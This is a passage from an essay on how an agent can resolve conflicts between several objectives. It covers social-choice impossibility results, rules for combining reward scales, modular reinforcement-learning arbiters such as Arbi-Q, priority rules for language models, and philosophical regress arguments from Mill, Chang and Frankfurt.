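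The reply is even weaker for a designer. Doyle and Wellman argue that no one can find every conflict in advance, and that there would be too many to settle by hand. One of their examples is the "Nixon diamond", a standard puzzle in research on reasoning. Quakers are typically pacifists, Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. We could find out whether Nixon was a pacifist, but the answer would not settle other conflicts of the same form. Likewise, a designer who writes an arbiter for modules that don't exist yet cannot know which combinations of rankings it will face.

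Ruling out some rankings also helps only if it rules out the right ones. Suppose the options lie along a line, such as distance from cover, and each objective has an ideal point and ranks options lower the further they are from it. Majority rule then produces no cycle, because with an odd number of objectives the middle ideal point beats every other option. The rabbit's three rankings do not fit this pattern, because however we arrange A, B and C on a line, one objective ranks the middle option last. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) extends Arrow's theorem to restricted sets of rankings and finds that the strong form of the impossibility depends on whether a certain kind of cycle remains possible.

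Another objection is that strategic voting is not a concern when the voters are a machine's objectives. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, traces Arrow's result to two constraints that may not apply to AI systems: individuals' preferences cannot be compared, and voters must have no reason to misreport theirs. The second constraint belongs not to Arrow's theorem but to a related one about voting rules that nobody can manipulate, which *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* states beside Arrow's. Eckersley is right that an arbiter can often ignore the second constraint, since it may be able to read a module's values directly. But values that are read accurately can still be on incomparable scales, so the first constraint is the important one, and an agent can escape it only if somebody supplies a way to compare them.

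That may be difficult even inside one agent. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* (2020) considers an agent that gives some credence to each of several moral theories without knowing how to compare their scales. It recommends that a theory's influence depend on how likely the agent thinks the theory is, not on the size of the numbers the theory uses. This leads to a voting system, so Arrow's theorem applies again. The paper says that random voting, a possible way around the theorem, has serious problems of its own.

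### What the numbers would have to mean

Most ways out of the theorem assume that the scores carry more information than Sen's extension allows. An agent can also leave some pairs of options unranked, but if it wants a complete ranking, it has to decide which features of its scales are real. Take three new options, with a score for food followed by a score for safety: A (10, 1), B (6, 4) and C (2, 8). The table shows what three rules choose when someone changes the safety scale:

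| Safety scores | Largest sum | Largest product | Highest lower score |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | A | B | B |
| Multiplied by 10 | C | B | A |
| Increased by 20 | A | A | A |

Adding the two scores gives A 11 points and B and C 10 each, so A wins. If every safety score is multiplied by ten, the sums become 20, 46 and 82, and C wins. Adding 20 to every safety score instead raises all the sums equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. Adding scores therefore assumes that the two scales have the same unit, but their zero points can differ.

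Multiplying the scores gives 10, 24 and 16, and B has the highest product whichever unit is used. But adding 20 points to every safety score changes the products to 210, 144 and 56, and A then has the highest. Multiplying requires each scale to have a real zero, but it doesn't require a unit of food to be comparable with a unit of safety.

The rule in the last column picks the option whose lower score is highest. It requires equal scores on the two scales to mean the same level of success, so either change can alter its choice. Eckersley discusses a smoother version called softmin, which gives priority to the lowest score without ignoring the rest, and says it too has a version of the exchange-rate problem.

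The product rule also assumes an exchange rate between objectives, but it is one between percentage changes. Multiplying scores is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so a 1 per cent gain in food counts as much as a 1 per cent gain in safety. If an agent cubed the food score before multiplying, the products would be 1,000, 864 and 64, and A would win. Changing the units would not affect this ranking either. Treating the objectives equally is therefore an extra assumption that the scores do not justify.

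The product rule is best known from the bargaining theory of the mathematician John Nash. In his solution, two parties choose the outcome that maximises

(first party's score − *d*₁) × (second party's score − *d*₂)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are what the parties get if they fail to agree. Outcomes that leave either party below that level are out. If someone adds 20 to all the safety scores, *d*₂ goes up by 20 as well, and the product does not change. Nash's rule is thus the product rule with a chosen zero.

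For two people, the zero has a plain meaning, since each can walk away. Food and safety cannot walk away from the same rabbit. We might take the zero to be what happens if the rabbit does nothing, or what each objective would get under some standard routine, but the choice matters:

| Food and safety without agreement | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 and 0 | 5 | 4 | ruled out | A |
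| 0 and 0 | 10 | 24 | 16 | B |
| 0 and 3 | ruled out | 6 | 10 | C |

Any of the three options can win, depending on what would happen without an agreement. The rule avoids the impossibility because it uses this outcome as a third point in every comparison between two options. An agent that uses the rule has to explain why the outcome without an agreement deserves such influence.

Range normalisation rescales the scores on each scale so that the worst available score becomes 0 and the best becomes 1, with the rest in proportion, and then adds the results. The totals therefore don't depend on the unit or zero point of each original scale. For A, B and C, the totals are 1, 0.93 and 1, so A and C tie, and both rank above B.

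If we now add an option D (0, 1), the rabbit has no reason to choose it, because the other three options all Pareto-dominate it. But D lowers the worst food score from 2 to 0, which raises B from 0.5 to 0.6 on the food scale and C from 0 to 0.2, while A stays at 1. The totals become 1 for A, 1.03 for B and 1.2 for C, so adding D has moved B ahead of A and made C the best option.

This failure, which Independence is meant to rule out, also occurs in a widely used method of training AI systems. People compare pairs of responses, and developers fit a single reward to all the comparisons. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, the fitted ranking of two responses depends on which other comparisons are in the data.

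An agent could avoid the problem by fixing the ends of each scale in advance, for instance at the least and most food a rabbit could ever find in an hour. Useless options would then make no difference. But the agent would be creating a shared unit by assuming that going from the worst to the best possible food is worth exactly as much as going from the worst to the best possible safety.

### Harsanyi's theorem

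So far, adding has been only one rule among several. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi gives conditions under which an agent has to add. Suppose that each objective rates a gamble by its expected score, which is the average of the possible scores weighted by their probabilities, and that the agent as a whole also rates gambles by the expected value of some overall score. Suppose too that if every objective is indifferent between two gambles, the agent is indifferent as well. Then, for food and safety,

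overall score = *w*₁ × food + *w*₂ × safety + a constant

If the agent also prefers any gamble that is better for one objective and no worse for the other, both weights are positive.

A coin toss shows why. The assumption about indifference requires two gambles with the same expected food and expected safety to have the same overall rating, so the rating can depend only on those two expected scores. A fair toss between A (10, 1) and C (2, 8) has expected scores of 6 for food and 4.5 for safety, halfway between the scores of A and C. The agent also rates gambles by expected value, so its rating of the toss must be halfway between its ratings of A and C. The same reasoning applies to every other pair of options and every other probability, so the overall score must be linear in food and safety. Another unit of food must add the same amount whether the rabbit already has much or little, and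 that amount is the weight *w*₁.

A local score that only counts blades of grass may not satisfy the first assumption. A hungry rabbit may prefer 4 units of food for certain to an even chance of 8 or nothing, although both average 4 units. The food score must already reflect that preference for the assumption to hold.

The theorem also rules out B, which can never have the highest weighted sum when the weights are positive, because a coin toss between A and C offers the same expected food and more expected safety. B has the highest product, so an agent that uses the product rule has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions. If it rates gambles by their expected product, the toss is worth 13, the average of 10 and 16, and B is worth 24, so the agent turns down a gamble that is better for safety and equally good for food. If it multiplies the expected scores instead, as Nash's rule does, the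 toss is worth 27, so the agent prefers the toss to both of its possible outcomes, A at 10 and C at 16.

People sometimes have a good reason for such a preference, as when two people want something only one can have and a coin toss gives both a fair chance. It is harder to see why an agent would need to be fair to its own appetites. An agent may have an ordinary reason to mix options over time, but adding already allows for it. A rabbit that takes A one day and C the next gets 12 for food and 9 for safety, while one that takes B on both days gets 12 and 8.

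Harsanyi's theorem does not provide the weights. An agent that weights the objectives equally chooses A, by 11 to 10. An agent that counts safety double gets scores of 12, 14 and 18, and chooses C. Both agents satisfy every assumption. Changing the unit of safety does not help to choose between them, since an agent could multiply the safety scores by ten, divide their weight by ten and behave exactly as before. The theorem shows that a rational agent of this kind acts as if it had an exchange rate between its objectives, but any positive rate is consistent with the assumptions.

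A rate that looks sensible in familiar cases may also fail in others. Eckersley considers adding a population's total well-being to its average well-being, at a rate that seems right for the world's present population. If technology allowed a much larger population, the total could become so large that the average no longer meaningfully affected the decision.

### Objectives with different time horizons

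The theorem treats a decision as a single choice, but most agents make a series of decisions. Reinforcement learning usually assumes that a reward is Markovian, meaning that it depends only on the present situation and the agent's action. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* proves that some natural tasks with several objectives do not fit any single reward of this kind. Under the product rule, for example, the rabbit wants to maximise its total food multiplied by its total safety. The value of its next meal then depends on how safe the rabbit has been so far, so the same meal can differ in value for two rabbits in the same situation with different pasts.

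Weighted sums avoid this difficulty as long as all the objectives discount the future at the same rate. Suppose instead that the discount factor is 0.5 per step for food and 0.9 for safety, and that the rabbit gives the two objectives equal weight. In three steps it will reach a fork where it can gain either 10 units of food or 6 units of safety. At the start, the food is worth 10 × 0.5³, or 1.25, and the safety is worth 6 × 0.9³, or about 4.4, so the rabbit plans to choose safety. When it reaches the fork, the food is worth 10 and the safety 6, so it chooses food, even though it has learned nothing new and its weights haven't changed.

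To keep to its plan, the rabbit would have to multiply the weight of food by 0.5 and the weight of safety by 0.9 at every step. This is easy to program because it needs only one extra number for each objective. But the reward then depends on how long ago the rabbit began. A second rabbit that starts at the fork, with the same objectives and prospects, would choose the food.

The agent must therefore either abandon plans for no new reason or let its history affect its exchange rate. If its history affects the rate, the more patient objective gradually comes to outweigh the other. After ten steps, the weight of food relative to safety has fallen to less than 0.3 per cent of its starting value, and it continues to fall. Someone also has to decide when the count begins, because the objectives don't specify a starting date.

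## How does a higher-level objective decide between the others?

A higher-level objective can determine how much of one local objective to give up for another, which the local objectives don't specify themselves. The arbiter may have its own reward and learn from it which module to put in charge. It may instead use a formula to combine the local scores into one number, or follow a fixed order of priority.

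### An arbiter with its own reward

Simpkins and Isbell built a learning arbiter for their simulated rabbit and named the method Arbi-Q. The rabbit lives on a grid of five squares by five and can move north, south, east or west. When it eats, new food appears on another square. When the wolf catches it, it reappears somewhere else and carries on, as in a video game. The food module and the wolf module keep their own rewards, and the arbiter gets a separate one:

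| What happens in the step | Arbiter's reward |
|---|---|
| The rabbit finds food | 1 |
| The rabbit avoids the wolf but finds no food | 0.5 |
| The rabbit meets the wolf | 0 |

Each step then runs as follows:

1. The arbiter observes the situation and chooses a module. It normally takes the one with the highest Q-value, which it estimates from its own reward. During training it sometimes chooses at random, so that it tries both.
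2. The chosen module picks a move, normally the one with its own highest Q-value, and the rabbit makes that move.
3. The arbiter receives 1, 0.5 or 0 and updates its Q-value for having chosen that module in that situation.
4. Both modules receive their own rewards and update their Q-values for the move, whichever of them was in charge.

With practice, the arbiter gives control to the wolf module when the wolf is close and to the food module when the wolf is far away.

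An example from Simpkins (2017), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning into a Programming Language*, shows how this protects the rabbit from mismatched reward scales. The wolf stands between the rabbit and the food, and the wolf module receives 0.5 for each safe step. After correcting a slip in the arithmetic that does not affect any of the choices, the Q-values are:

| | Toward the food | Away from it |
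|---|---|---|
| Food module | 0.8 | 0.62 |
| Wolf module | −0.4 | 0.95 |
| Sum | 0.4 | 1.57 |
| Sum with the food module's rewards multiplied by ten | 7.6 | 7.15 |

An arbiter that adds the modules' Q-values sends the rabbit away from the wolf at first, but toward the wolf once the food module's rewards are rescaled. Arbi-Q instead compares the value of putting each module in charge. The food module's value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0 = 0.5, because the rabbit is safe now but meets the wolf next. The wolf module's value is 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.95, so Arbi-Q chooses the wolf module. Multiplying the food module's rewards by ten changes neither value, because the module still proposes the same move and Arbi-Q uses nothing else from it.

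Simpkins and Isbell also tested Arbi-Q with the wolf module's rewards multiplied by ten, the change that had hurt the adding agent. They paused learning at regular intervals and measured the rabbit's average score per step over 1,000 trial runs. Arbi-Q ended with a score close to both its own and the adding agent's when the reward scales matched. It did equally well when its modules used ordinary Q-learning, which causes problems for agents that add.

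However, Simpkins and Isbell scored the agents by the arbiter's reward, which was 1 for food, 0.5 for a safe step and 0 for the wolf. Arbi-Q therefore trained on the quantity that the test measured, and the adding agent never received it. Simpkins and Isbell reply that a high score is the agent's overall goal, so it makes sense to train on it. That is reasonable, and the experiment is good evidence that an arbiter can pursue a given goal with badly matched modules, but it is not evidence that the goal is good.

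Compared with an uneventful step, the reward is 0.5 higher for a meal and 0.5 lower for meeting the wolf, so if we ignore discounting, eating once and dying once is as good as two uneventful steps. This is a strange result for an objective that Simpkins and Isbell describe as living longer. If the arbiter received −10 for meeting the wolf, it would have reason to put the wolf module in charge more often. Its three rewards therefore determine how much food is worth relative to safety, and a programmer has to choose them. Simpkins and Isbell admit that the choice is not obvious. They suggest asking why the agent should pursue each local objective, or imagining the score in a video game.

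Arbi-Q also cannot compromise within a single step. Suppose the food module values three moves at 10, 9 and 0, while the wolf module values them at 0, 9 and 10. The middle move is nearly the best for both, but the rabbit never makes it because neither module proposes it. Gupta, Anand and colleagues (2021), in *Action Selection For Composable Modular Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that this limitation matters in a version of the rabbit's world where the predator follows it almost constantly. Arbi-Q was unaffected by the modules' reward scales, but it learned slowly and settled on poor behavior. The rabbit ignored the predator when the food module was in charge, and ignored the food when the predator module was in charge.

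Gupta and colleagues' own arbiter gives each module a weight between 0 and 1 in each situation, multiplies the module's Q-values by that weight, and takes the action with the highest total. With weights of one half, the three moves score 5, 9 and 5, so the rabbit makes the middle one. The arbiter still learns from a global reward, but it now learns the weights. Arbi-Q is the special case in which one module has a weight of 1 and the rest have 0, and plain adding is the case in which every module always has the same weight. Gupta and colleagues report that their method outperformed both Arbi-Q and adding in the rabbit's world, on a racetrack and in the arcade game Qbert when the reward scales did not match. They deliberately picked scales on which adding did badly, so the comparison shows that adding can fail but doesn't show how often. In Qbert, adding did poorly even after they searched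 for suitable scales, which they think is because a module's importance changes from one situation to another.

In both methods, the arbiter's reward already defines a complete goal, so a single learner could pursue it without modules. Gupta and colleagues trained such a learner, and it eventually reached results similar to their own method's. The modules mainly save time. The five-by-five world has 15,625 possible situations. A single learner needs a value for each of four moves in every situation, or 62,500 values, while the arbiter needs a value for each of two modules, or 31,250. With four modules, that saving would disappear unless the arbiter could ignore part of the situation.

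### A formula over the scores

An arbiter can also apply a formula directly to the local scores. Suppose an animal has to choose where to spend the day. A meadow has plenty of food but no water, a spring has plenty of water but no food, and a marsh has a little of each:

| Place | Food | Water | Equal-weight average | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Spring | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
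| Marsh | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 16 |

An animal that maximizes a weighted sum of food and water never chooses the marsh, whatever the weights. If food has a weight of *w* and water a weight of 1 − *w*, the meadow scores 10*w*, the spring scores 10(1 − *w*) and the marsh scores 4. At least one of the weights is a half or more, so either the meadow or the spring scores at least 5. Yet neither dominates the marsh, which is the only place where the animal can both eat and drink. The animal would choose the marsh if it maximized the minimum or the product instead, provided that the scales have the units and zero points those rules require.

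A fair coin toss between the meadow and the spring gives the animal 5 units of food and 5 of water on average, which is more of each than the marsh offers. On any particular day, though, it still goes without one or the other. As in the earlier example with the product rule, the value of the toss depends on whether the animal applies the formula before or after averaging:

| Rule | Toss, formula before averaging | Toss, formula after averaging | Marsh |
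|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 5 | 5 | 4 |
| Minimum | 0 | 5 | 4 |
| Product | 0 | 25 | 16 |

The order makes no difference to the weighted sum, but it reverses the choice under the minimum and the product. The right order depends on whether a later surplus can make up for a zero. If the animal can store food and water in its body, a dry day does no harm as long as a wet one follows, so it should average first. If a day without water kills the animal, it should apply the formula to each outcome before averaging.

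Averaging first can also make an agent go back on its decision. Under the minimum, the animal prefers the coin toss, worth 5, to the marsh, worth 4. But if the coin toss selects the meadow, the meadow is now worth 0 and the marsh is still worth 4, so the animal goes to the marsh instead. The same happens if the toss selects the spring. The animal can benefit from the toss only if it commits itself in advance or keeps count of what it has already had.

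The minimum has another drawback when there are many objectives. Suppose doing nothing scores 0 on all of them. Any action that slightly harms one objective then has a negative minimum, so the agent prefers to do nothing. If an action has an independent 10 per cent chance of harming each of twenty objectives, the chance that it harms none is only about 12 per cent. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, call this tendency to do nothing decision paralysis. To avoid it, they look for formulas that relax the minimum, as softmin does.

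The most successful formula in their tests transforms each score *x* and then adds the results:

*f*(*x*) = ln(*x* + 1) if *x* is above 0

*f*(*x*) = 1 − e^(−*x*) if *x* is 0 or below

The meadow and the spring each score 2.40 under this formula and the marsh scores 3.22, so the animal goes to the marsh. But the formula can rank options differently from the minimum. Suppose one place has 10 units of food and 1 of water, and another has 2 of each. The second place has the higher minimum, but the first has the higher soft maximin score, 3.09 to 2.20. For positive scores, the formula gives the same ranking as adding 1 to every score and then applying the product rule.

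Below zero the penalty grows very quickly. The table shows how large a gain on one objective would have to be to make up for a loss on another, if both started at zero:

| Loss | Gain needed to make up for it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 594 |
| 3 | About 194 million |

This strongly protects against serious losses, but it also makes the agent's choices depend heavily on the unit of measurement. If someone measures the same loss in half-units, a loss of 1 becomes a loss of 2, and the agent may refuse a bargain it would have accepted before. Smith and colleagues designed their formulas for scores that mostly fall between −3 and 3, but they note that the scores in their tests varied much more widely.

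Those tests used four small grid worlds, with one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding damage. In one world, the agent delivered bottles and could drop and break them on the way. The researchers compared four soft formulas with an existing threshold method and repeated each test with one of the rewards multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100. All the methods eventually learned the tasks about equally well. During learning, the formula above did best across the widest range of conditions, but no method was clearly best overall. In the bottle world, multiplying the task reward by 100 only lowered the formula's score from 5.57 to 5.38, but multiplying the damage reward by 100 lowered it to −4.33.

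Like Simpkins and Isbell, Smith and colleagues needed an overall score to judge the results. They counted a unit of damage as 10 to 50 units of task performance, depending on the world, a weighting they describe as arbitrary. An agent that balanced damage and task performance differently would have scored lower, even if its formula did exactly what its designer wanted.

They also applied the formulas to Q-values, which are already averages over possible futures. This limits the protection against risk. Suppose one action is certain to score −1 for damage, while another has an even chance of 0 or −2. Both have a Q-value of −1, and the formula turns both into −1.72. If the formula were applied to each outcome before averaging, the certain loss would score −1.72 and the gamble −3.19. An agent that uses Q-values therefore avoids actions that do badly on average but has no special aversion to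 risking a disaster.

### A fixed order of priority

Under lexical priority, an objective affects the choice only when the options tie on every objective above it, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match. The agent needs no exchange rate between objectives, and changing the units in which an objective is measured doesn't change what the agent chooses. If the rabbit in the original example puts safety first, it stays in the burrow for as long as the risks elsewhere remain, however hungry it gets.

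The main objection is that a tiny gain in safety outweighs any loss of food. A bare hollow with a 98.001 per cent chance of survival would beat the hedge at 98 per cent, even if the hedge held enough food for a year. No finite exchange rate has this effect. Even if a percentage point of safety were worth 1,000 units of food, the hollow's extra safety would be worth 1 unit, less than the hedge's 3 units. Estimates of risk also rarely tie exactly, so in practice the food score would almost never matter.

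Lexical priority makes more sense when the top objective has only a few possible values. If it depends only on whether an action breaks a promise, for example, most available actions will tie, and the lower objectives will decide between them. A constraint creates such ties by dividing a continuous scale into acceptable and unacceptable levels. If the rabbit rules out every place with a survival chance below 95 per cent and then looks for the most food, it goes to the hedge. With a minimum of 90 per cent it goes to the meadow, and with 99 per cent it stays in the burrow.

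A strict constraint leaves the agent with no permitted option if every option violates it. The threshold method that Smith and colleagues tested avoids this problem by counting safety only up to the limit. The agent first brings safety as close to the limit as it can, then maximises the other objective. *MedConstBench* (2026) gives a rule for choosing between sets of written principles for a medical language model that also avoids the problem. The deployer names a priority principle, and the rule considers only sets that lower no principle's score by more than 0.1 compared with using no set. It then picks the one that scores highest on the priority principle. Using no set always meets the condition, so at least one option remains.

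Thresholds answer the objection for most small differences, but not for those that cross the threshold. The rabbit rejects a path with a survival chance of 94.9 per cent however much grass grows there, but accepts one at 95 per cent. Above the threshold the problem reverses, and the rabbit would go from 99.9 per cent to 95 per cent for one extra blade of grass. Smith and colleagues suggest that a gradual decline in priority may be closer to what people value. They also point out that a suitable threshold may be impossible to specify in advance.

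A limit on risk must also specify a period of time. A rabbit that takes a risk with a 98 per cent chance of survival every hour has only about a 36 per cent chance of surviving fifty hours. If the limit applies to the whole fifty hours instead, the risk the rabbit may take now depends on the risks it plans to take later. The order of priority does not determine the limit or the period.

### Language models and the postponed exchange rate

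Developers of language models use similar methods. A model may receive separate reward signals in training, such as one for being helpful and another for avoiding harm, which the developers have to combine. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) describes a weighted sum as the standard way to combine them in machine learning. Written rules of conduct can instead set an order of priority. In *Constitutional Value Potentials*, Che and Wu (2026) gave small open models the same requests under opposite rules, such as harmlessness before helpfulness and the reverse. For three of the models, the direction of the rule alone predicted violations with a score between 0.69 and 0.72, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. This suggests that the models followed the rules more readily in one direction than in the other.

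In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 requests that set two values against each other and checked five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification. Where the models disagreed most, a majority of three AI judges found problems with all five answers in 9.7 per cent of cases, compared with 0.7 per cent where they disagreed least. This only partly tests whether models follow a ranking, because the judges assessed the whole specification and often disagreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues also trace some failures to the specification itself, which requires models both to assume good intentions and to avoid providing dangerous information. For some requests, every possible answer breaks one of these principles.

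Spizzirri argues that methods with several objectives only postpone the choice of an exchange rate between them. An agent can keep a list of undominated options, but to act it must pick one, whether by using a hidden weighting, breaking the tie arbitrarily or asking a person. In Spizzirri's view, telling a model to be helpful and harmless states the conflict without resolving it. The same point applies to the arbiter's three rewards in Arbi-Q, the units in soft maximin and the rabbit's 95 per cent limit. The objection shows that a rule can settle every conflict without justifying the exchange rate it contains. This is not a reason to do without such rules, since an agent has to act somehow.

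Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in *The Hard Part Is ∆*, defend explicit rules because other people can inspect them. In their proposal, a system first checks whether better measurement would remove the conflict. If not, it excludes options that break fixed constraints and scores the rest by several moral theories, weighted by the probability it assigns to each theory being true. It records which rule decided the case. They have not reported results from any model, but their example of a doctor's assistant choosing whether to give a prognosis bluntly or gently illustrates the advantage of writing the rule down. They say that changing the weights of two theories from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3 can reverse the choice.

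The change cannot reverse the choice under the scaling that Hughes and Nguyen suggest, which gives each theory's best available option a score of 1 and its worst a score of 0. With only two options, the overall score of the one that the first theory favors falls from 0.9 to 0.7, while the other's rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The choice would reverse only on a scale that put a wider gap between the two options under the second theory than under the first. Because Hughes and Nguyen state their scaling, a critic can find this problem and propose another scale, but would still need a reason to prefer it.

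## What decides between higher-level objectives?

A higher-level objective can settle a conflict between the objectives below it, but there are usually several higher-level objectives, and they may conflict too. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill argued in *A System of Logic* that if there were several ultimate principles of conduct, the same action might be right under one and wrong under another, and people would need "some more general principle as umpire between them". He concluded that there can be only one ultimate standard.

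Mill came to this question through the practical arts. Every art starts from the premise that its goal is desirable, which no scientific finding can supply. Builders assume that having buildings is good, and doctors assume that curing disease is good. They seldom have to defend these assumptions, because hardly anyone denies them, but they do when two goals compete, as when a town can pay for new houses or a new hospital but not both. Mill thought that people would then need general principles about which goals are worth pursuing and which come first.

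Mill was right that a conflict calls for a decision, but the decision doesn't have to come from a principle. Friends who cannot agree on a film can toss a coin. A panel of judges can decide a case by majority vote even if each judge relies on a different principle. Mill mentions philosophers who do without a single standard because they suppose that people can perceive, through a moral sense, what the principles are and which takes priority. He replies that this sense would cover only morality, so people would still need a general principle for the rest of life. But he is assuming that the rest of life needs a principle, which is the point in dispute.

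Okapal describes a view of this kind, named after the twentieth-century philosopher W. D. Ross, on which judgment balances the competing principles in each case. Okapal is sympathetic to the view but grants that its defenders have traditionally said little about how this judgment works. That is a serious gap for anyone who has to program an agent, but it doesn't show that making the judgment requires a further principle.

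Even if every conflict did need a principle, different conflicts could have different ones. One rule might settle conflicts between honesty and kindness, and another those between kindness and fairness. Mill's argument is stronger when several rules apply at once. If honesty comes before kindness, kindness before fairness and fairness before honesty, a case that involves all three has no winner, much like the rabbit's choice of burrow under majority rule. So the rules have to be consistent with each other, but many consistent sets of rules have no general principle behind them.

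Mill could answer that a complete and consistent set of rules is itself a single standard. His conclusion would then be true but tell us very little, because any agent that decided every case consistently would have one standard, even if that standard were a table of thousands of unrelated entries. Mill wanted a standard like happiness, which he names at the end of the chapter but declines to defend there.

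### A more inclusive value

*All Things Considered* (Chang, 2004) gives a reason to think a table would not be enough. Chang thinks that when we judge one option better than another "all things considered", we usually compare them by a more comprehensive value, which includes the competing values as parts and determines how much each counts.

Suppose a philosophy department has to choose between Aye, who is original but knows little history of philosophy, and Bea, who is unoriginal but slightly more sensitive to history. Chang thinks the department should clearly hire Aye, because philosophical talent includes both originality and historical sensitivity, and Aye has more of that talent. In *Putting Together Morality and Well-Being*, she calls such a value a covering value. Unlike Mill, she does not claim that one value covers every conflict.

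Many covering values have no name. In one of Chang's examples, a diner chooses between a cheap sandwich, healthy broccoli and a tasty steak. If the broccoli is best all things considered, Chang holds that some value combines cost, health and taste, although English has no word for it. She points out that people could recognise sexual harassment before they had a term for it. She allows two exceptions. A person can stipulate the weights, as she does when planning an evening of one part higher learning to two parts silly humor. And if one option Pareto-dominates another, nobody needs weights to compare them.

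Chang's most important argument concerns disagreement. If the department's standard were only a table of weights for originality, clarity and so on, two members who accepted the same table could not disagree about how much originality should count. Anyone who gave it a different weight would be using a different table. But people can agree that they want the best philosopher and still disagree about how much originality matters. Chang concludes that whatever determines the weights must have some content apart from the weights. The purpose "to appoint a philosopher" has no such content, and "to get the best philosopher" has it only because it relies on an idea of philosophical talent.

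A critic may object that positing a nameless value explains nothing, since it only restates the claim that one option is better. Chang's own test makes this objection more precise. Members who disagree about talent can discuss what made philosophers of undoubted talent good, but two diners who disagree about health and cost may have no comparable cases to discuss. If they know the nameless value only through verdicts like the one in dispute, then as far as they can tell it is just a table of weights. The value might still have content that nobody has worked out, as harassment once did, but an agent cannot use it to find an exchange rate until somebody works that content out.

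Okapal criticises a different step, Chang's argument that values cannot fix their own weights. Chang imagines God choosing between one candidate's technical skill and another's teaching style without knowing the circumstances. She says even God could not choose, because there is no fact about how the two compare apart from circumstances. Okapal replies that this reason restates the conclusion, so it would not persuade anyone who thinks values have weights of their own.

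Covering values can also compete with each other. Chang says one should choose Wittgenstein over A. J. Ayer if what matters is philosophical talent, but Ayer if it is entertaining people at a cocktail party. Something has to determine which of these matters. Chang treats this as a separate normative question and sets aside how people answer it, so on her account the original problem can recur at a higher level.

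### How the regress works

Suppose the rabbit choosing between the burrow, the hedge and the meadow has two possible higher-level objectives. One is to live as long as possible, which, as before, sets the exchange rate at 1, so the rabbit chooses the hedge. The other is to raise as many young as possible, which requires more food and sets the rate at 2. The meadow then scores highest, with 106 points to the hedge's 104. To have a reason for choosing one objective over the other, the rabbit seems to need a third objective, which will also have alternatives.

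The general argument has four steps:

1. Two objectives favor different options, so the agent looks for a higher-level objective to decide between them.
2. At least two higher-level objectives could do this, and they favor different options.
3. To choose between these for a reason, the agent needs an objective at the next level up.
4. At that level too, at least two candidates favor different options, so step 3 applies again.

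The series of higher-level objectives continues forever if three assumptions hold at every level: a rival objective would lead to a different choice, no objective can justify itself, and only a further objective can justify choosing one objective over another.

The first assumption often fails. If raising young set the rate at 1.5 instead of 2, the hedge would score 102.5 and the meadow 102. The rabbit would then choose the hedge under either higher-level objective, and it would not have to rank them until it reached a field where they led to different choices.

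The second assumption is harder to avoid. Suppose a programmer uses each candidate set of rewards to grade the agent trained on it. Multiplying a set of rewards by ten would give its agent ten times the score for the same behavior. Even with the scales fixed, every candidate would pass its own test, because an agent that learned perfectly would score at least as well on its own rewards as any rival.

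In practice the regress begins when somebody has to choose the arbiter's rewards or weights, as the programmers of Arbi-Q did. If another programmer proposed different rewards, nobody could choose between the two sets by experiment without a way to score the results, and scoring with either set would favor the agent trained on it. A search program could choose the rewards instead, but somebody would have to give it a score to maximise, as Humphrys did. Eventually a person has to choose a number, and the program will run whether or not they have a reason for it.

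### Desires about desires

The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described a similar hierarchy within a person. People want things such as cigarettes, but they also have desires about their own desires. A man trying to give up smoking may want his wish for good health, rather than his craving, to determine what he does. For Frankfurt, this higher desire places the man on one side of the conflict, which explains how he can regard the craving as something that happens to him even though it is his own.

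Gary Watson objected that a desire about desires is still only a desire. Adding it to a conflict adds another competing desire but doesn't explain why the new one should have any special authority. The smoker may also want to be the kind of person who sometimes gives in to a craving. He would then need a third-order desire to decide between his two second-order ones.

Piper, in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, also finds an infinite regress in Frankfurt's original account, and argues that utilitarianism leads to the same regress. Piper thinks the concept of utility is either empty or inconsistent, so a utilitarian who treats maximising utility as the final goal, and judges all other goals by it, could justify any goal at all. Someone who thinks utility has a definite meaning can reject this argument, but would still have to explain why utility should come first.

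Frankfurt argued that a person can end the regress by committing wholeheartedly to a desire. He compared this to checking a sum. Someone who has checked it and has no reason to expect a different result can stop, although he could always check again. Similarly, a wholehearted person doesn't need a higher desire to support the commitment, because he has no doubt left to resolve.

Piper reports that Frankfurt extended this answer to utilitarians. A utilitarian who thinks it extremely unlikely that he will ever have to give up one of his central values can be as wholeheartedly committed to it as he is confident of keeping it. Piper asks how wholehearted that is. If the commitment depends on a forecast, it seems it should weaken whenever he becomes less confident in the forecast.

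The comparison with arithmetic also fails because a sum has a correct answer however confident anyone feels, and careful checking makes a correct answer more likely. Frankfurt has not shown that wholeheartedness makes a desire more likely to deserve priority. A man's wholehearted commitment to revenge explains why he stops deliberating and why the desire is fully his own, but it does not give the desire authority over his other aims. Watson suggested looking at what a person judges to be worth having instead of at higher-order desires.

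### Uncertainty about moral theories

A person who is unsure which moral theory is true faces a similar series of questions. Suppose she is 70 per cent confident in one theory and 30 per cent in another, and they disagree about what she should do. She could follow the more probable theory or weigh the two by their probabilities. If she is unsure which rule is right, she seems to need another rule for responding to that uncertainty, and she may be unsure about that one too. In *Metanormative regress*, Tarsney (2024) looks for a way out of this series.

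The philosopher Brian Weatherson stops the regress at the first step by denying that there is a right way to respond to uncertainty about norms. If lying is wrong, it is wrong even for people who doubt that it is, and no further norm adjusts the answer to their doubts. But this view doesn't help a person who wants to do the right thing and doesn't know which theory is true.

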